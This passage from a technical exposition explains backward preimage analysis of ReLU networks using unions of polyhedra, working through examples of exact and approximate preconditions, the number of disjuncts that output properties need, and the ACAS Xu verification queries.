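3. Apply the substitution formula for the layer's weighted sums to every polyhedron that remains.
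4. After undoing the first layer, intersect each polyhedron with the input region and again discard the empty ones.

The analyser can treat each polyhedron separately because the preimage of a union is the union of the preimages:

f⁻¹(Y1 ∪ Y2) = f⁻¹(Y1) ∪ f⁻¹(Y2).

The same rule allows an output property to contain an "or". For example, a property that accepts either of two classes starts the analysis with two polyhedra instead of one. For a network with k layers of n ReLUs, Forets and Schilling give a worst case of about 2^(kn) polyhedra.

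Before ReLUs became popular, Maire (1999), in *Rule-extraction by backpropagation of polyhedra*, carried unions of polyhedra backwards through a trained network to turn it into readable rules. Networks then usually had smooth activation functions, so Maire's algorithm approximated these with piecewise-linear functions. According to Forets and Schilling, the early work also made assumptions that exclude ReLUs, such as bounded activations. They extended the method to ReLUs and argued that researchers in formal verification had largely overlooked the earlier result.

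### The exact precondition for class 1

For the small network, the analysis starts from h1 + h2 ≥ 1 and considers four activation patterns. The last step replaces z1 with x1 + x2 and z2 with x1 − x2. The areas below are for the pieces inside the input square, which has area 4.

| ReLU 1 | ReLU 2 | Condition on z | Condition on x | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| active | active | z1 ≥ 0, z2 ≥ 0, z1 + z2 ≥ 1 | x1 ≥ 1/2, −x1 ≤ x2 ≤ x1 | 0.75 |
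| active | inactive | z1 ≥ 1, z2 ≤ 0 | x1 + x2 ≥ 1, x2 ≥ x1 | 0.25 |
| inactive | active | z1 ≤ 0, z2 ≥ 1 | x1 + x2 ≤ 0, x1 − x2 ≥ 1 | 0.25 |
| inactive | inactive | 0 ≥ 1 | impossible | 0 |

The first piece is a quadrilateral with corners (0.5, 0.5), (1, 1), (1, −1) and (0.5, −0.5). The other two are triangles on its slanted sides, with their third corners at (0, 1) and (0, −1). The pieces overlap only along their edges, so their areas add up to 1.25, and class 1 wins on 31.25% of the input square. The earlier approximate preconditions only bounded this share between 4% and 50%.

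The exact set also gives the largest ε for which the network is robust at the input (0.8, 0.1). Every input with x1 ≥ 1/2 gets class 1, but every input (x1, 0.1) with 0.49 ≤ x1 < 1/2 gets class 2, so the largest ε is 0.3. The earlier checks showed only that the property holds at 0.2 and fails at 0.4. Once an analyser has the preimage, it can answer such questions about other inputs without going through the network again.

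A backward analysis is also useful when the relevant input region is unknown. Forets and Schilling trained a small network to approximate x²/20, using 100 samples of x between −20 and 20, and asked which inputs produce an output between 100 and 105. The analysis returned two intervals, from −80.88 to −77.35 and from 68.46 to 71.48. The parabola itself takes those values when |x| is between 44.72 and 45.83, so the network had extrapolated badly. A forward analysis would have required guessing the input region, and searching the training range would have missed all of these inputs. The preimage of the outputs y ≤ 0 was empty, which proved that the network never outputs a negative number.

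### Why joining the pieces destroys the guarantee

Describing the class-1 inputs takes at least three polyhedra. The network assigns class 1 to the points (0, 1), (0, −1) and (0.5, 0), but class 2 to the midpoint between any two of them. Polyhedra are convex, so each of the three points needs its own polyhedron.

If an analyser joins the three pieces, it gets their convex hull, the right half of the input square. The hull has area 2 and contains (0, 0), where both ReLUs output 0 and the network outputs class 2. Class 2 covers 37.5% of the hull's area, so an input's being in the hull does not guarantee its class.

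Joining the pieces before intersecting them with the input region would be worse. The pieces extend without limit to the left, right, top and bottom of the (z1, z2) plane, so the smallest polyhedron that contains them all is the whole plane, which puts no condition on the input.

The same join is safe in a forward analysis, where extra points can cause a false alarm but not a false proof. In a backward analysis, the extra points are inputs that violate the output property, so the result, x1 ≥ 0 in this example, is only a necessary precondition.

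Some tasks can use over-approximated preimages. Urban, Christakis and colleagues (2019), in *Perfectly Parallel Fairness Certification of Neural Networks*, prove fairness by checking that the input sets for different classes don't overlap once the analyser ignores a sensitive input such as age. Enlarging those sets can only make the proof harder, so a proof that succeeds is still valid. A robustness guarantee needs a sufficient precondition, which an analyser can get from an exact union, an under-approximation, or the complement of an over-approximated set of bad inputs.

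### Keeping the pieces separate

The operations of the powerset polyhedral domain are exact, so the computed precondition is both sufficient and necessary. Milanese and Miné (2023) use this exactness in a backward analysis of C programs in *Generation of Violation Witnesses by Under-Approximating Abstract Interpretation*. They point out that a single polyhedron can under-approximate two separate pieces only by keeping one of them. With sets of polyhedra, the union and intersection operators built for over-approximation also work for under-approximation.

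The number of polyhedra can double with every ReLU, and Urban and colleagues describe the resulting analysis as exact but "extremely slow".

An analyser can reduce the computation by dropping pieces. Every piece lies inside the preimage, so any selection of pieces is still a sufficient precondition. In the small network, the quadrilateral alone covers 60% of the exact preimage's area. Forets and Schilling suggest choosing one piece after each layer of ReLUs and following only that piece backwards. If it becomes empty further back, the search returns to the last choice and tries another piece. They noticed that most pieces were empty in wide networks, where listing all patterns was infeasible, so the search can backtrack many times.

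The choice of pieces matters as well as their number. The activation patterns give pieces that meet only at their edges, but the pieces of an exact union may overlap. In the small network, the analyser could drop the condition −x1 ≤ x2 ≤ x1 from the quadrilateral, because every input with x1 ≥ 1/2 gets class 1 whatever its activation pattern. The enlarged piece has area 1 and covers 80% of the preimage.

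Milanese and Miné also enlarge polyhedra in this way, partly because the enlarged set may make another polyhedron redundant. Small polyhedra have a further disadvantage in programs with random choices. A simplified version of their example adds a random amount between 0 and 8 to a variable y and requires the result to lie between 0 and 8. Starting from y = 0 always works. But if the analyser stores the target as two separate halves, from 0 to 4 and from 4 to 8, it finds no valid starting value, because none guarantees a result in one particular half. This loss can't occur in an ordinary trained network, where each input has exactly one output.

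### Under-approximating with one polyhedron

Miné instead keeps a single polyhedron throughout and treats an if-statement as two requirements. If the test succeeds, the first branch must lead to an acceptable result, and if the test fails, the second branch must. A starting state has to meet both, so the analyser intersects two sets instead of joining two pieces, and the intersection of two polyhedra is exact.

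For a ReLU, let A be the set of values for which the active formula gives an acceptable result. The first requirement concerns only values with z ≥ 0, so it permits everything in A together with everything where z is negative. This set is usually not convex. Miné's analysis finds a polyhedron inside it as follows:

1. Add z ≥ 0 to the inequalities that describe A.
2. Delete any other inequality that has become redundant.
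3. Delete z ≥ 0 again.

The second step removes limits that only affected negative z. For example, if A is −1 ≤ z ≤ 1, adding z ≥ 0 makes the lower limit of −1 redundant. After the deletions, only z ≤ 1 remains, which is exact in this case.

The small network shows how the method can lose precision. Starting again from h1 + h2 ≥ 1, the second ReLU gives two requirements, h1 + z2 ≥ 1 for the active case and h1 ≥ 1 for the inactive case. The three steps don't simplify either one, so the analyser keeps both inequalities for all values of z2. For the first ReLU, the active case turns them into z1 + z2 ≥ 1 and z1 ≥ 1. The inactive case can never satisfy the property, but z1 ≥ 1 already excludes it. In terms of the inputs, the precondition is

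x1 ≥ 1/2 and x1 + x2 ≥ 1.

Every input that satisfies these inequalities gets class 1, so the guarantee is sound. However, the set has an area of only 0.375 inside the input square, which is 30% of the exact preimage's area. The half-plane x1 ≥ 1/2 would be a better single polyhedron, but the method doesn't find it because the method requires h1 ≥ 1 even where the second ReLU is active and contributes to the sum.

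Miné reports that the backward analysis has the same algorithmic complexity as a forward polyhedral analysis, although operations on general polyhedra can still take a lot of computation. The operators are not optimal, and Miné describes one of their heuristics, for sets that lie entirely on the boundary of a test, as fragile. Miné presented the work as preliminary and tried it on a toy programming language.

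Milanese and Miné later extended the analyser, Banal, with sets of polyhedra and support for part of the C language. On 63 faulty programs from a verification competition, it found and confirmed an error in 16, while three leading tools did so in 37, 43 and 44. Part of the difference comes from 25 programs that used language features Banal did not support. *Under-approximating Memory Abstractions* (Milanese and Miné, 2024) builds on the same operators in a backward analysis of C programs.

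### Taking the complement of the bad inputs

An analyser can also start from the unacceptable outputs. It computes an over-approximation of the inputs that lead to them, then takes every input outside that set as the precondition. The set contains all the bad inputs, so the remaining inputs are good. Joins are safe again, since enlarging the over-approximation can only shrink the precondition.

This method works perfectly on the small network. Class 2 wins where h1 + h2 is below 1, and for simplicity the analyser can use h1 + h2 ≤ 1, which also includes the ties. All four activation patterns now give a non-empty piece, but together they form a single polyhedron:

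x1 ≤ 1/2, x1 + x2 ≤ 1 and x1 − x2 ≤ 1.

The join therefore adds nothing. An input lies outside this polyhedron if it violates at least one of its inequalities, so the precondition for class 1 is x1 > 1/2 or x1 + x2 > 1 or x1 − x2 > 1. This is the exact preimage apart from the ties, and it is the union of three overlapping half-planes.

The bad set is convex here because h1 + h2 is a convex function of the input. The inputs for which a convex function is at or below a threshold always form a convex set, but the inputs for which it is at or above the threshold usually do not. Most networks have both positive and negative weights after their ReLUs, so their sets of bad inputs are usually not convex.

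Miné objects that the complement of a single polyhedron can't describe a range such as 0 ≤ j ≤ 5. The bad values lie on both sides of the range, so a polyhedron that contains all of them also contains everything in between, and its complement is empty. The same happens in a network when bad inputs surround a region of good ones. To preserve that region, the analyser has to keep several polyhedra for the bad inputs, and computing their complement can take a lot of computation. The complement of one polyhedron with m inequalities is a union of m half-spaces. A point outside N such polyhedra violates at least one inequality from each, so the analyser has to consider up to m^N combinations.

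Kafle, Gallagher and colleagues reduce this loss of precision for ordinary programs in *An iterative approach to precondition inference using constrained Horn clauses* (2018). They express a program as logical implications, over-approximate its unsafe starting states, and take the complement. They then repeatedly transform the program so that each case has its own version of the code. Each case yields its own constraints, so the final condition can contain an "or". One of their programs is safe exactly when b ≠ |2a − 200|, which no single polyhedron can express.

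A related method over-approximates both the safe and the unsafe starting states. In Kafle, Gange and colleagues (2018), in *Precondition Inference via Partitioning of Initial States*, any state that lies only in the first set is certainly safe, and any state that lies only in the second is certainly unsafe. The analysis then starts again on the overlap. Their example is a loop that subtracts 1 from both a and b for as long as a is at least 1, and must end with b at least 0:

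1. The first useful round finds that safe states need b ≥ 0, and that unsafe states need b < 0 or a ≥ 1.
2. States with b ≥ 0 and a ≤ 0 are therefore safe, states with b < 0 are unsafe, and the overlap consists of states with b ≥ 0 and a ≥ 1.
3. A second round, limited to the overlap, finds that safe states need b ≥ a and unsafe states need a > b.

These last two conditions exclude each other, so the analysis has classified every state and the precondition is exact. If they overlapped, the analysis would continue to divide the overlap, and each round would require two more analyses. Both methods by Kafle and colleagues target programs with loops, but the same reasoning applies to a classifier if the analyser over-approximates both the set of inputs for the desired class and the set for the other classes.

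### Other activation functions

The backward calculation works for any activation function made of finitely many linear pieces. The analyser needs one case for each piece, with its formula and the range of z where it applies. For example, a function that limits z to between −1 and 1 has three cases, so a layer of n such functions has up to 3ⁿ patterns. A unit that outputs the largest of several inputs has one case for each input that could be the largest.

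When z is negative, the leaky ReLU outputs h = a·z, where a is a small slope, instead of 0. In the backward formula, the diagonal matrix D therefore contains a instead of 0 for each inactive neuron. If both ReLUs in the small network are leaky with slope 0.1, the second row of the table changes from z1 ≥ 1 to z1 + 0.1·z2 ≥ 1, which is 1.1·x1 + 0.9·x2 ≥ 1 in terms of the inputs. The corner of the triangle at (0, 1) moves to about (0.09, 1), and the area falls from 0.25 to about 0.23.

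Unlike an ordinary ReLU, a leaky ReLU with a positive slope gives a different output for every input. The preimage of a bounded set is therefore bounded, so the analyser can enclose it in a box. Forets and Schilling tried this on a network with two inputs and two layers of leaky ReLUs. Using boxes to compute the activations' preimages was about 100 times faster than the exact calculation, but the result was coarser and is only a necessary precondition.

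The sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), rises from 0 to 1 along a smooth curve with no linear pieces. Because σ is strictly increasing, the analyser can still undo a range for a single neuron exactly by applying the inverse function to both ends of the range. An inequality involving several neurons, such as σ(z1) + σ(z2) ≥ 1.5, is harder to undo. If z1 and z2 are equal, each must be at least about 1.10. As z1 grows, z2 can fall towards 0 but never reach it. The set of solutions has a curved boundary, so no finite union of polyhedra can represent it exactly.

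One remedy is to track only a range of values for each neuron. Thrun developed this method, called validity interval analysis, to extract if-then rules from networks. It passes the ranges forwards and backwards through a network, and each pass can narrow them further. Forets and Schilling repeated one of Thrun's experiments on a sigmoid network with two inputs. When they restricted one input and the output, the backward pass narrowed the range of the other input, which a forward pass can't do. In another case the ranges became empty, which proved that no input satisfied all the restrictions. However, the method ignores the relations between neurons, so the remaining ranges may still contain inputs that violate the property.

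Another remedy is to replace the sigmoid with a piecewise-linear function, as Maire did. To get a sufficient precondition for σ(z1) + σ(z2) ≥ 1.5, the analyser can use a piecewise-linear function that never exceeds σ, because if the sum of the approximations reaches 1.5, the sum of the sigmoids does too. Where a sigmoid has a negative coefficient in such an inequality, the analyser needs a function that never falls below σ. More linear pieces bring the precondition closer to the true preimage, but each piece adds a case for every neuron.

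## When does an output property need exponentially many polyhedra?

A backward analysis starts with a set of polyhedra describing the acceptable outputs and carries each one back through all the layers. Starting with a thousand polyhedra therefore takes roughly a thousand times as much computation as starting with one, even before any hidden ReLU adds its own cases. Depending on the property, the starting number for a network with m outputs can be 1, grow in proportion to m, or double with every extra output. The most common properties of classifiers need few polyhedra.

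### Properties that stay small

As in the small network, "class c wins" is a single polyhedron, with one inequality y_c ≥ y_i for each of the m − 1 rivals i. In the parking example of Zhang and colleagues, "lot 1 has the largest score" takes three inequalities because there are four lots. Local robustness uses the same output set. *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (2026) expresses it by requiring the smallest margin y_c − y_i over all rivals to be positive. In the fairness analysis of Urban and colleagues, the highest output determines the outcome, so the backward pass starts with one polyhedron for each class.

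"Class c does not win" means that at least one rival has a higher score. This is a union of m − 1 half-spaces, y_i > y_c, and no union of fewer polyhedra equals it. For each rival i, class c loses at the output where y_c = 0, y_i = 1 and every other score is −3. Halfway between any two of these outputs, both rivals score −1 and class c wins. No two of the outputs can therefore share a polyhedron, by the midpoint argument used for the class-1 inputs of the small network. Most of the lower bounds below use the same argument with other points.

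A property stated with an "if" usually contains an implicit "or". Shriver, Elbaum and Dwyer (2021), in *DNNV*, give the example of a network that sorts pictures of clothing into ten classes. If it classifies a picture as a coat, it must score "pullover" at least as high as "sneaker". An output is therefore acceptable if any of the nine other classes outscores "coat" or if "pullover" scores at least as high as "sneaker", so the acceptable outputs form a union of ten half-spaces. The violations form a single polyhedron defined by ten inequalities.

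Range properties also need few polyhedra. If every output must stay between a lower and an upper limit, the acceptable set is a single box with 2m inequalities, where m is the number of outputs. If at least one output must leave its range, the acceptable set is the outside of the box, a union of 2m half-spaces. A naive encoding of this second property uses a separate cell for each combination of outputs below, within or above their ranges, excluding the one where all are within range. This gives 3^m − 1 cells. With ten outputs, that is 59,048 cells, although 20 half-spaces cover the same set.

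The half-spaces overlap, and some methods need disjoint pieces, as Zhang and colleagues do for their input sets. Even then, 2m pieces are enough. Each piece requires outputs 1 to i − 1 to be within range and output i to be outside its range on one side. The descriptions are longer, with 2m² inequalities in total instead of 2m.

### Two separate ranges for every output

Suppose a network answers m yes-or-no questions at once, where a positive output y_i means yes and a negative one means no. An engineer may want to exclude marginal answers by requiring |y_i| ≥ t for every i, for some margin t > 0. Each output then has two separate acceptable ranges, so the acceptable set consists of 2^m regions, one for each combination of signs. Ten outputs give 1,024 regions and twenty give 1,048,576.

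No smaller set of polyhedra can cover the acceptable set exactly. If we pick one point from each region, any two of these points differ in the sign of at least one output y_i. The line segment between them crosses y_i = 0, where the property fails. Because polyhedra are convex, a polyhedron inside the acceptable set can contain at most one of the points.

The bound also applies to the inputs, because a ReLU network is continuous. If two inputs produce different combinations of signs, some output passes through zero on the line between them, so the two inputs cannot belong to the same polyhedron. The exact precondition therefore needs at least one polyhedron for every combination that the network can produce with the required margin.

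The small network shows this with two outputs. Treat y1 and y2 as separate answers with a threshold of 0.5, and require both to be at least 0.25 away from it. Since y1 = h1 and y2 = 1 − h2, each of h1 and h2 must be at most 0.25 or at least 0.75. Both limits are positive, so the same limits apply to z1 and z2 before the ReLUs. In terms of the inputs, the precondition is

(x1 + x2 ≤ 0.25 or x1 + x2 ≥ 0.75) and (x1 − x2 ≤ 0.25 or x1 − x2 ≥ 0.75).

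Two diagonal strips of bad inputs cross and leave four regions, which contain (0, 0), (0.5, 0.5), (0.5, −0.5) and (0.8, 0) respectively. Each region gives a different combination of answers, so the precondition needs exactly four polyhedra.

A network often can't produce every combination of labels. *Taming the Sigmoid Bottleneck* (2023) studies multi-label classifiers, which can give one input several labels. If the output layer has low rank, some combinations are impossible for any input, and the paper uses a linear programme to test individual combinations. Suppose the last hidden layer has three neurons and feeds 20 labels without bias terms. Each label's score then changes sign on a plane through the origin, and 20 such planes divide three-dimensional space into at most 382 regions, so at most 382 of the 1,048,576 combinations are possible. If an analyser adds the labels one at a time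 and discards empty combinations as it goes, its list never exceeds 382.

### Total deviation, and the difference between disjuncts and inequalities

Another exponential case arises when an engineer wants to find the inputs that move a network's output far from a reference output r. One measure of distance is the total deviation |y1 − r1| + … + |ym − rm|, also called the L1 norm of the difference. The condition that the total is at least t is a union of half-spaces of the form

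±(y1 − r1) ± (y2 − r2) ± … ± (ym − rm) ≥ t,

with one half-space for each of the 2^m choices of signs. All of them are necessary. For each choice of signs, take the point where every output deviates by t/m in the chosen direction, so that the total is exactly t. Halfway between two such points, the deviations with opposite signs cancel and the total falls below t.

If the total must instead be at most t, the same 2^m expressions must all be at most t. This gives a single polyhedron with 2^m inequalities. For example, the diamond |z1| + |z2| ≤ 0.8 has four. An extra inequality takes much less computation than an extra disjunct, because it only adds a row to the matrix that the analyser multiplies by each layer's weights, while an extra disjunct requires another pass through the network.

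Extra variables can also remove most of the inequalities. If the analyser introduces a variable u_i for each output, requires u_i ≥ y_i − r_i and u_i ≥ r_i − y_i, and limits the sum of the u_i to t, it needs 2m + 1 inequalities instead of 2^m. Extra variables can't merge disjuncts in the same way. Removing them from a polyhedron leaves a convex set, so the polyhedron still can't cover two acceptable points whose midpoint is unacceptable.

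The number of polyhedra needed depends on the choice of distance. If the engineer measures the largest single deviation instead of the total, the condition "at least t" describes the outside of a box, including its boundary, and 2m half-spaces are enough to represent it.

### Being among the top k

Image classifiers with many classes often count as correct if the right class has one of the k highest scores. With m classes, class c is in the top k if at most k − 1 other classes score higher. To describe this with polyhedra, the analyser chooses k − 1 other classes that may have any score, and requires y_c ≥ y_i for the remaining m − k. Each choice gives one polyhedron, so there are C(m − 1, k − 1) polyhedra, where C(n, r) is the number of ways to choose r things from n.

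Each choice needs its own polyhedron. Each choice gives a point with y_c = 0, the chosen rivals at 1 and the others at −0.5. Halfway between the points for two different choices, every rival in either choice has a positive score. More than k − 1 rivals are then above class c, so the midpoint is unacceptable.

For a fixed k, the number of polyhedra grows only polynomially with m, but it can still be enormous. With 1,000 classes and k = 5, it is about 41 billion. If k grows in proportion to m, the number grows exponentially. For example, 21 classes with k = 11 need 184,756 polyhedra.

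| Property | Disjuncts | Inequalities in each | Disjuncts for m = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| class c wins | 1 | m − 1 | 1 |
| class c does not win | m − 1 | 1 | 9 |
| every output within its range | 1 | 2m | 1 |
| some output outside its range | 2m | 1 | 20 |
| class c in the top k | C(m − 1, k − 1) | m − k | 126 for k = 5 |
| total deviation at most t | 1 | 2^m | 1 |
| total deviation at least t | 2^m | 1 | 1,024 |
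| every output in one of two ranges | 2^m | m | 1,024 |

### Properties that count labels or pixels

Top-k accuracy is a counting property, and others arise in networks with many outputs. *MultiGuard* (2022), a defence for multi-label classifiers, guarantees that a certain number of an image's true labels are among the predicted ones. It uses random noise rather than polyhedra, so it doesn't have to list the possible sets of labels. If a classifier predicts every label with a positive score, a polyhedral analysis would need C(T, e) disjuncts to express "at least e of the T true labels are predicted", one for each set of e true labels. That is 20 disjuncts for at least three of six labels, and 184,756 for at least ten of twenty.

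Segmentation networks, which assign a class to every pixel of an image, have far more outputs. Suppose such a network labels a patch of 100 pixels. The number of polyhedra depends on how the property combines the pixels:

- If every pixel must keep its correct class, the acceptable set is one polyhedron, however many pixels there are.
- If at least 95 of the 100 pixels must keep their class, there are C(100, 95) disjuncts, about 75 million.
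- If every pixel may belong to either of two acceptable classes, such as road or pavement, and at least one other class exists, there are 2^100 disjuncts, about 10³⁰.

The strictest of these properties is the simplest to write down, but it is still hard to verify. *Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space* (2025) reports that existing deterministic methods do not scale to segmentation networks because the networks are too large and complex. This would remain true even if the output property were a single polyhedron.

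### How "and" multiplies "or"

The two-range property has the logical form that usually causes exponential growth, an "and" of several "or"s. A powerset of polyhedra needs the opposite form, an "or" of "and"s, called disjunctive normal form. Each "and" of linear inequalities in it is one polyhedron. With two outputs the conversion is

(A1 or B1) and (A2 or B2) = (A1 and A2) or (A1 and B2) or (B1 and A2) or (B1 and B2).

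An "and" of k clauses with c alternatives each expands into an "or" of c^k terms. Negating a union of k polyhedra with c inequalities each produces such an "and", so the complement can take up to c^k terms.

That is only an upper bound, and it can be far too high when a network has few outputs. For example, the region outside ten triangles in the plane gives 3¹⁰ = 59,049 terms. But the lines through the triangles' 30 sides divide the plane into at most 466 regions, so 466 polyhedra always suffice. For a fixed number of outputs, the number of such regions grows only polynomially with the number of inequalities. A property can therefore need exponentially many polyhedra only if the number of outputs also grows.

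The number of polyhedra also depends on whether the analysis starts from the acceptable outputs or from the violations. The two-range property has 2^m acceptable disjuncts but only m kinds of violation, since a violation requires some output to lie strictly between −t and t. The violations of "total deviation at least t" form a single polyhedron. For these two properties, an analyser that over-approximates the bad inputs and takes the complement can start with far fewer polyhedra, although taking the complement may bring back the large number of cases. The top-k property with k near m/2 needs exponentially many disjuncts from either starting point. Class c misses the top k if some k rivals all beat it, which gives C(m − 1, k) disjuncts, or 167,960 in the example with 21 classes.

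### Forty-two queries for an aircraft controller

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for aircraft, and verification researchers have used its networks as a benchmark for years. According to Shriver and colleagues, it has 45 networks, each with five inputs, six layers of 50 neurons and five outputs. The outputs are scores for "clear of conflict", weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right, and the system chooses the option with the lowest score. The benchmark has ten properties, several of which contain an "or".

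*Compiling High-Level Neural Network Specifications into VNN-LIB Queries* (Daggitt, Kokke and Atkey, 2024) describes a compiler that translates readable specifications into queries for verifiers. Each query describes a violation, and the verifier looks for an input that produces it. The compiler turned the ten properties into 42 queries in about half a second. Daggitt and colleagues note that an "or" can produce exponentially many queries, but they leave this out of their analysis of compilation time because solving that many queries would take much longer than writing them.

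Expanding the violations by hand also gives 42:

| Property | Requirement | Acceptable disjuncts | Violations after direct expansion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | one score stays below a limit | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | "clear of conflict" does not have the highest score | 4 | 1 |
| 3, 4 | "clear of conflict" does not win | 4 each | 1 each |
| 5, 9, 10 | one particular advice wins | 1 each | 4 each |
| 6 | "clear of conflict" wins, on two separate input regions | 1 | 8 |
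| 7 | neither strong turn wins | 3 | 2 |
| 8 | "clear of conflict" or weak left wins | 2 | 16 |

Property 8 accounts for 16 of the 42. For a violation, some advice must score lower than "clear of conflict", and some advice must score lower than "weak left". Each condition has four alternatives, giving 4 × 4 = 16 combinations. One is contradictory because it requires each of the two scores to be lower than the other. Another six lie inside other combinations, so an analyser that compares disjuncts in pairs can reduce the list to nine.

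Three of the nine disjuncts for property 8 would be enough. If neither "clear of conflict" nor weak left has the lowest score, then weak right, strong left or strong right does, and its score is below both of theirs. Each of these three cases needs only two inequalities. The other six disjuncts are redundant, but comparing the disjuncts in pairs doesn't reveal this, because covering any one of the six takes two of the three cases together. With this shorter form of property 8, the whole benchmark would need 29 queries. The acceptable set of property 7 shrinks from 16 combinations to three in the same way.

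With five outputs, even careless expansion is manageable, but it creates more opportunities for mistakes because the verifier has to combine the results for the disjuncts correctly. A property holds only if every violating disjunct is impossible. *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (2026) reports a bug that could make an open-source verifier wrongly declare a property proved when an earlier disjunct was possible but the last one was not. The bug affected an optional preliminary step based on mixed-integer programming.

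### Turning the property into one number

A tool can avoid writing out the disjuncts by adding a few units to the end of the network to compute whether the property holds. Liu and colleagues do this in PreBoxes, their tool for finding sufficient preconditions, because earlier precondition methods usually accept only a convex set of outputs. The extended network has a single output, which is positive if the input satisfies the property, negative if the input violates it and zero on the boundary.

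The construction follows the structure of the formula:

1. Write each inequality as g ≥ 0, where g is a weighted sum of the outputs plus a constant.
2. For an "and", take the minimum of the parts, which is at least 0 exactly when all of them are.
3. For an "or", take the maximum, which is at least 0 exactly when one of them is.

(Liu and colleagues encode the violation instead of the property, so the minimum and maximum trade places, but the final number has the same meaning.) For the two-range property on the small network, the result is

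s = min(|y1 − 0.5|, |y2 − 0.5|) − 0.25.

The absolute values come from the "or"s, since |a| is the maximum of a and −a. The input (0.3, 0.8) has the outputs 1.1 and 1, so s = 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25 and the property holds. The input (0.8, 0.1) has the outputs 0.9 and 0.3, so s = 0.2 − 0.25 = −0.05 and the property fails.

ReLUs can compute all of this. An absolute value takes one ReLU, because |a| = a + 2·max(−a, 0). The minimum of two numbers also takes one, because min(a, b) = a − max(a − b, 0). For m outputs, the two-range property needs m absolute values and m − 1 minimums, so ten outputs require 19 extra ReLUs instead of 1,024 polyhedra.

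Isac, Zohar and colleagues (2023), in *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem*, prove a general result of this kind. Any combination of linear inequalities with "and", "or" and "not" can become the condition that one output is at least 0, and the number of extra neurons grows in proportion to the length of the formula. For "a ≥ 0 and b ≥ 0" they use the expression

−max(−a, 0) − max(−b, 0),

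which is 0 if both inequalities hold and negative otherwise. Unlike the minimum, it doesn't show by how much an acceptable output satisfies the property. To express "not", Isac and colleagues add an input ε between 0 and 1 that must be positive, and replace a < 0 by −a − ε ≥ 0. This works well in a search for one counterexample, since the verifier only has to find some suitable ε. An analyser that computes a precondition would have to eliminate ε again, because it isn't one of the network's real inputs.

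Shriver and colleagues use a mixed approach that encodes the property's "and"s in the network but lists its "or"s separately. Their tool negates the property, converts it to disjunctive normal form, and creates a separate verification problem for each disjunct. In each problem, it adds one ReLU to the network for each inequality in the disjunct. Each ReLU outputs the amount by which its inequality fails, and the tool sums these outputs. The sum is 0 exactly when the original network's output lies in the violating polyhedron. The tool also replaces each strict inequality a < b with a ≤ b′, where b′ is the largest representable number below b. This is valid for floating-point numbers but not for exact real numbers.

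A property that is a single polyhedron doesn't need maximum or minimum units. Björklund and colleagues add a linear layer with one output for each inequality and require every output to be at least 0.

### Where the cases go

The scalar encoding shortens the description of the property but can't reduce the number of polyhedra in an exact answer. The lower bounds apply to the set of acceptable outputs, whichever formula describes it. An exact backward analysis of the extended network therefore has to handle the same cases as soon as it undoes the added units.

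For s ≥ 0 on the small network, the analyser first undoes the minimum. The smaller of |y1 − 0.5| and |y2 − 0.5| must be at least 0.25, and either could be the smaller, so there are two cases. Each absolute value then has a positive and a negative case, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 polyhedra in the output plane. These are the four original regions, each cut in half along the line where the two distances are equal. The result is exact, but it has twice as many polyhedra as the direct description.

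The number of unnecessary pieces grows with m. If one unit computes the minimum of all m distances, with a case for each distance that could be the smallest, the analysis produces m·2^m pieces, or 10,240 for ten outputs. If m − 1 ReLUs compute the minimum step by step, each has two cases and the total rises to 2^(2m − 1), or 524,288. An analyser that recognises the minimum can avoid these extra pieces by treating "minimum at least 0.25" as an intersection, but it still needs the 2^m sign combinations.

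The encoding is more useful to a verifier that checks a given input region, because it can often decide whether the property holds without considering every case. For example, in the square around (0.3, 0.8) with ε = 0.1, interval bounds show that z1 is between 0.9 and 1.3 and z2 is negative, so y1 has the same range as z1 and y2 is exactly 1. Both distances from the threshold are at least 0.4, so s is at least 0.15 and the property holds. The verifier doesn't have to split on the absolute values, whose arguments have fixed signs, or on the minimum, where the lower bound is enough. Similarly, if a network has ten outputs and the bounds fix the signs of seven, at most eight of the 1,024 combinations remain.

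Some verifiers delay splitting even when a sign is uncertain. *Reluplex* (2017) describes an early example, which keeps a candidate assignment of values to all neurons and repairs one violated constraint at a time. Albarghouthi explains that such repairs can repeat in an endless cycle, so the verifier splits a ReLU into its two cases after a set number of repairs to it. The limit was five in tests on the ACAS Xu networks, where the tighter bounds often settled all the remaining ReLUs once about 10% had been split. The same strategy applies to the added units because they are also made of ReLUs.

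*A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2017) points out that in the worst case Reluplex splits the problem into one subproblem for every possible activation pattern. How many splits a verifier needs also depends on which ReLUs it splits. In *Learning to Split* (2025), a learned rule for choosing them solved more of the original ACAS Xu queries than any other rule tested, and took less time on average.

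The standard query language leaves the choice of strategy to the verifier. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) gives the language a formal grammar in which "and" and "or" can be nested to any depth, so the two-range property takes one short clause for each output. The verifier can expand the query into disjuncts, add units to the network, or branch on a clause only when its bounds are too weak to decide that clause.

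## What does propagating backwards through the layers add to the cost?

A backward analyser may need to consider both cases of every ReLU of unknown status for every polyhedron it carries. If the analysis starts with D polyhedra from the output property and the network has n such ReLUs, it can end with up to D × 2ⁿ candidates. This bound is the same however the ReLUs are divided into layers. Undoing a layer of 12 and then a layer of 8, for example, multiplies the number of polyhedra by 2¹² and then by 2⁸, or by 2²⁰ in total. If ten outputs must each lie in one of two ranges, D is 2¹⁰, or 1,024, and with 20 ReLUs the bound is about 1.07 billion polyhedra.

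The small network produces fewer polyhedra than its bound allows. Its two-range property accepts h1 and h2 if each is at most 0.25 or at least 0.75, so D is 4. Since n is 2, there are 16 candidates. Seven are empty because they require an inactive ReLU to output at least 0.75. The other nine are non-empty, although four polyhedra would describe the same inputs.

Some networks do need exponentially many polyhedra, even if D is 1. Since |a| = max(a, 0) + max(−a, 0), a network with ten inputs, 20 ReLUs and one output can compute

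y = |x1| + |x2| + … + |x10|.

Suppose each input lies between −1 and 1 and the property is the single half-space y ≥ 5. Its preimage is the set of inputs whose absolute values sum to at least 5. Describing this set exactly takes at least 2¹⁰ = 1,024 polyhedra, so going back through one layer turns one polyhedron into 1,024 even with the best choice of polyhedra. The bound of 2²⁰ is still about a thousand times higher than this minimum.

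### Activation patterns that no input produces

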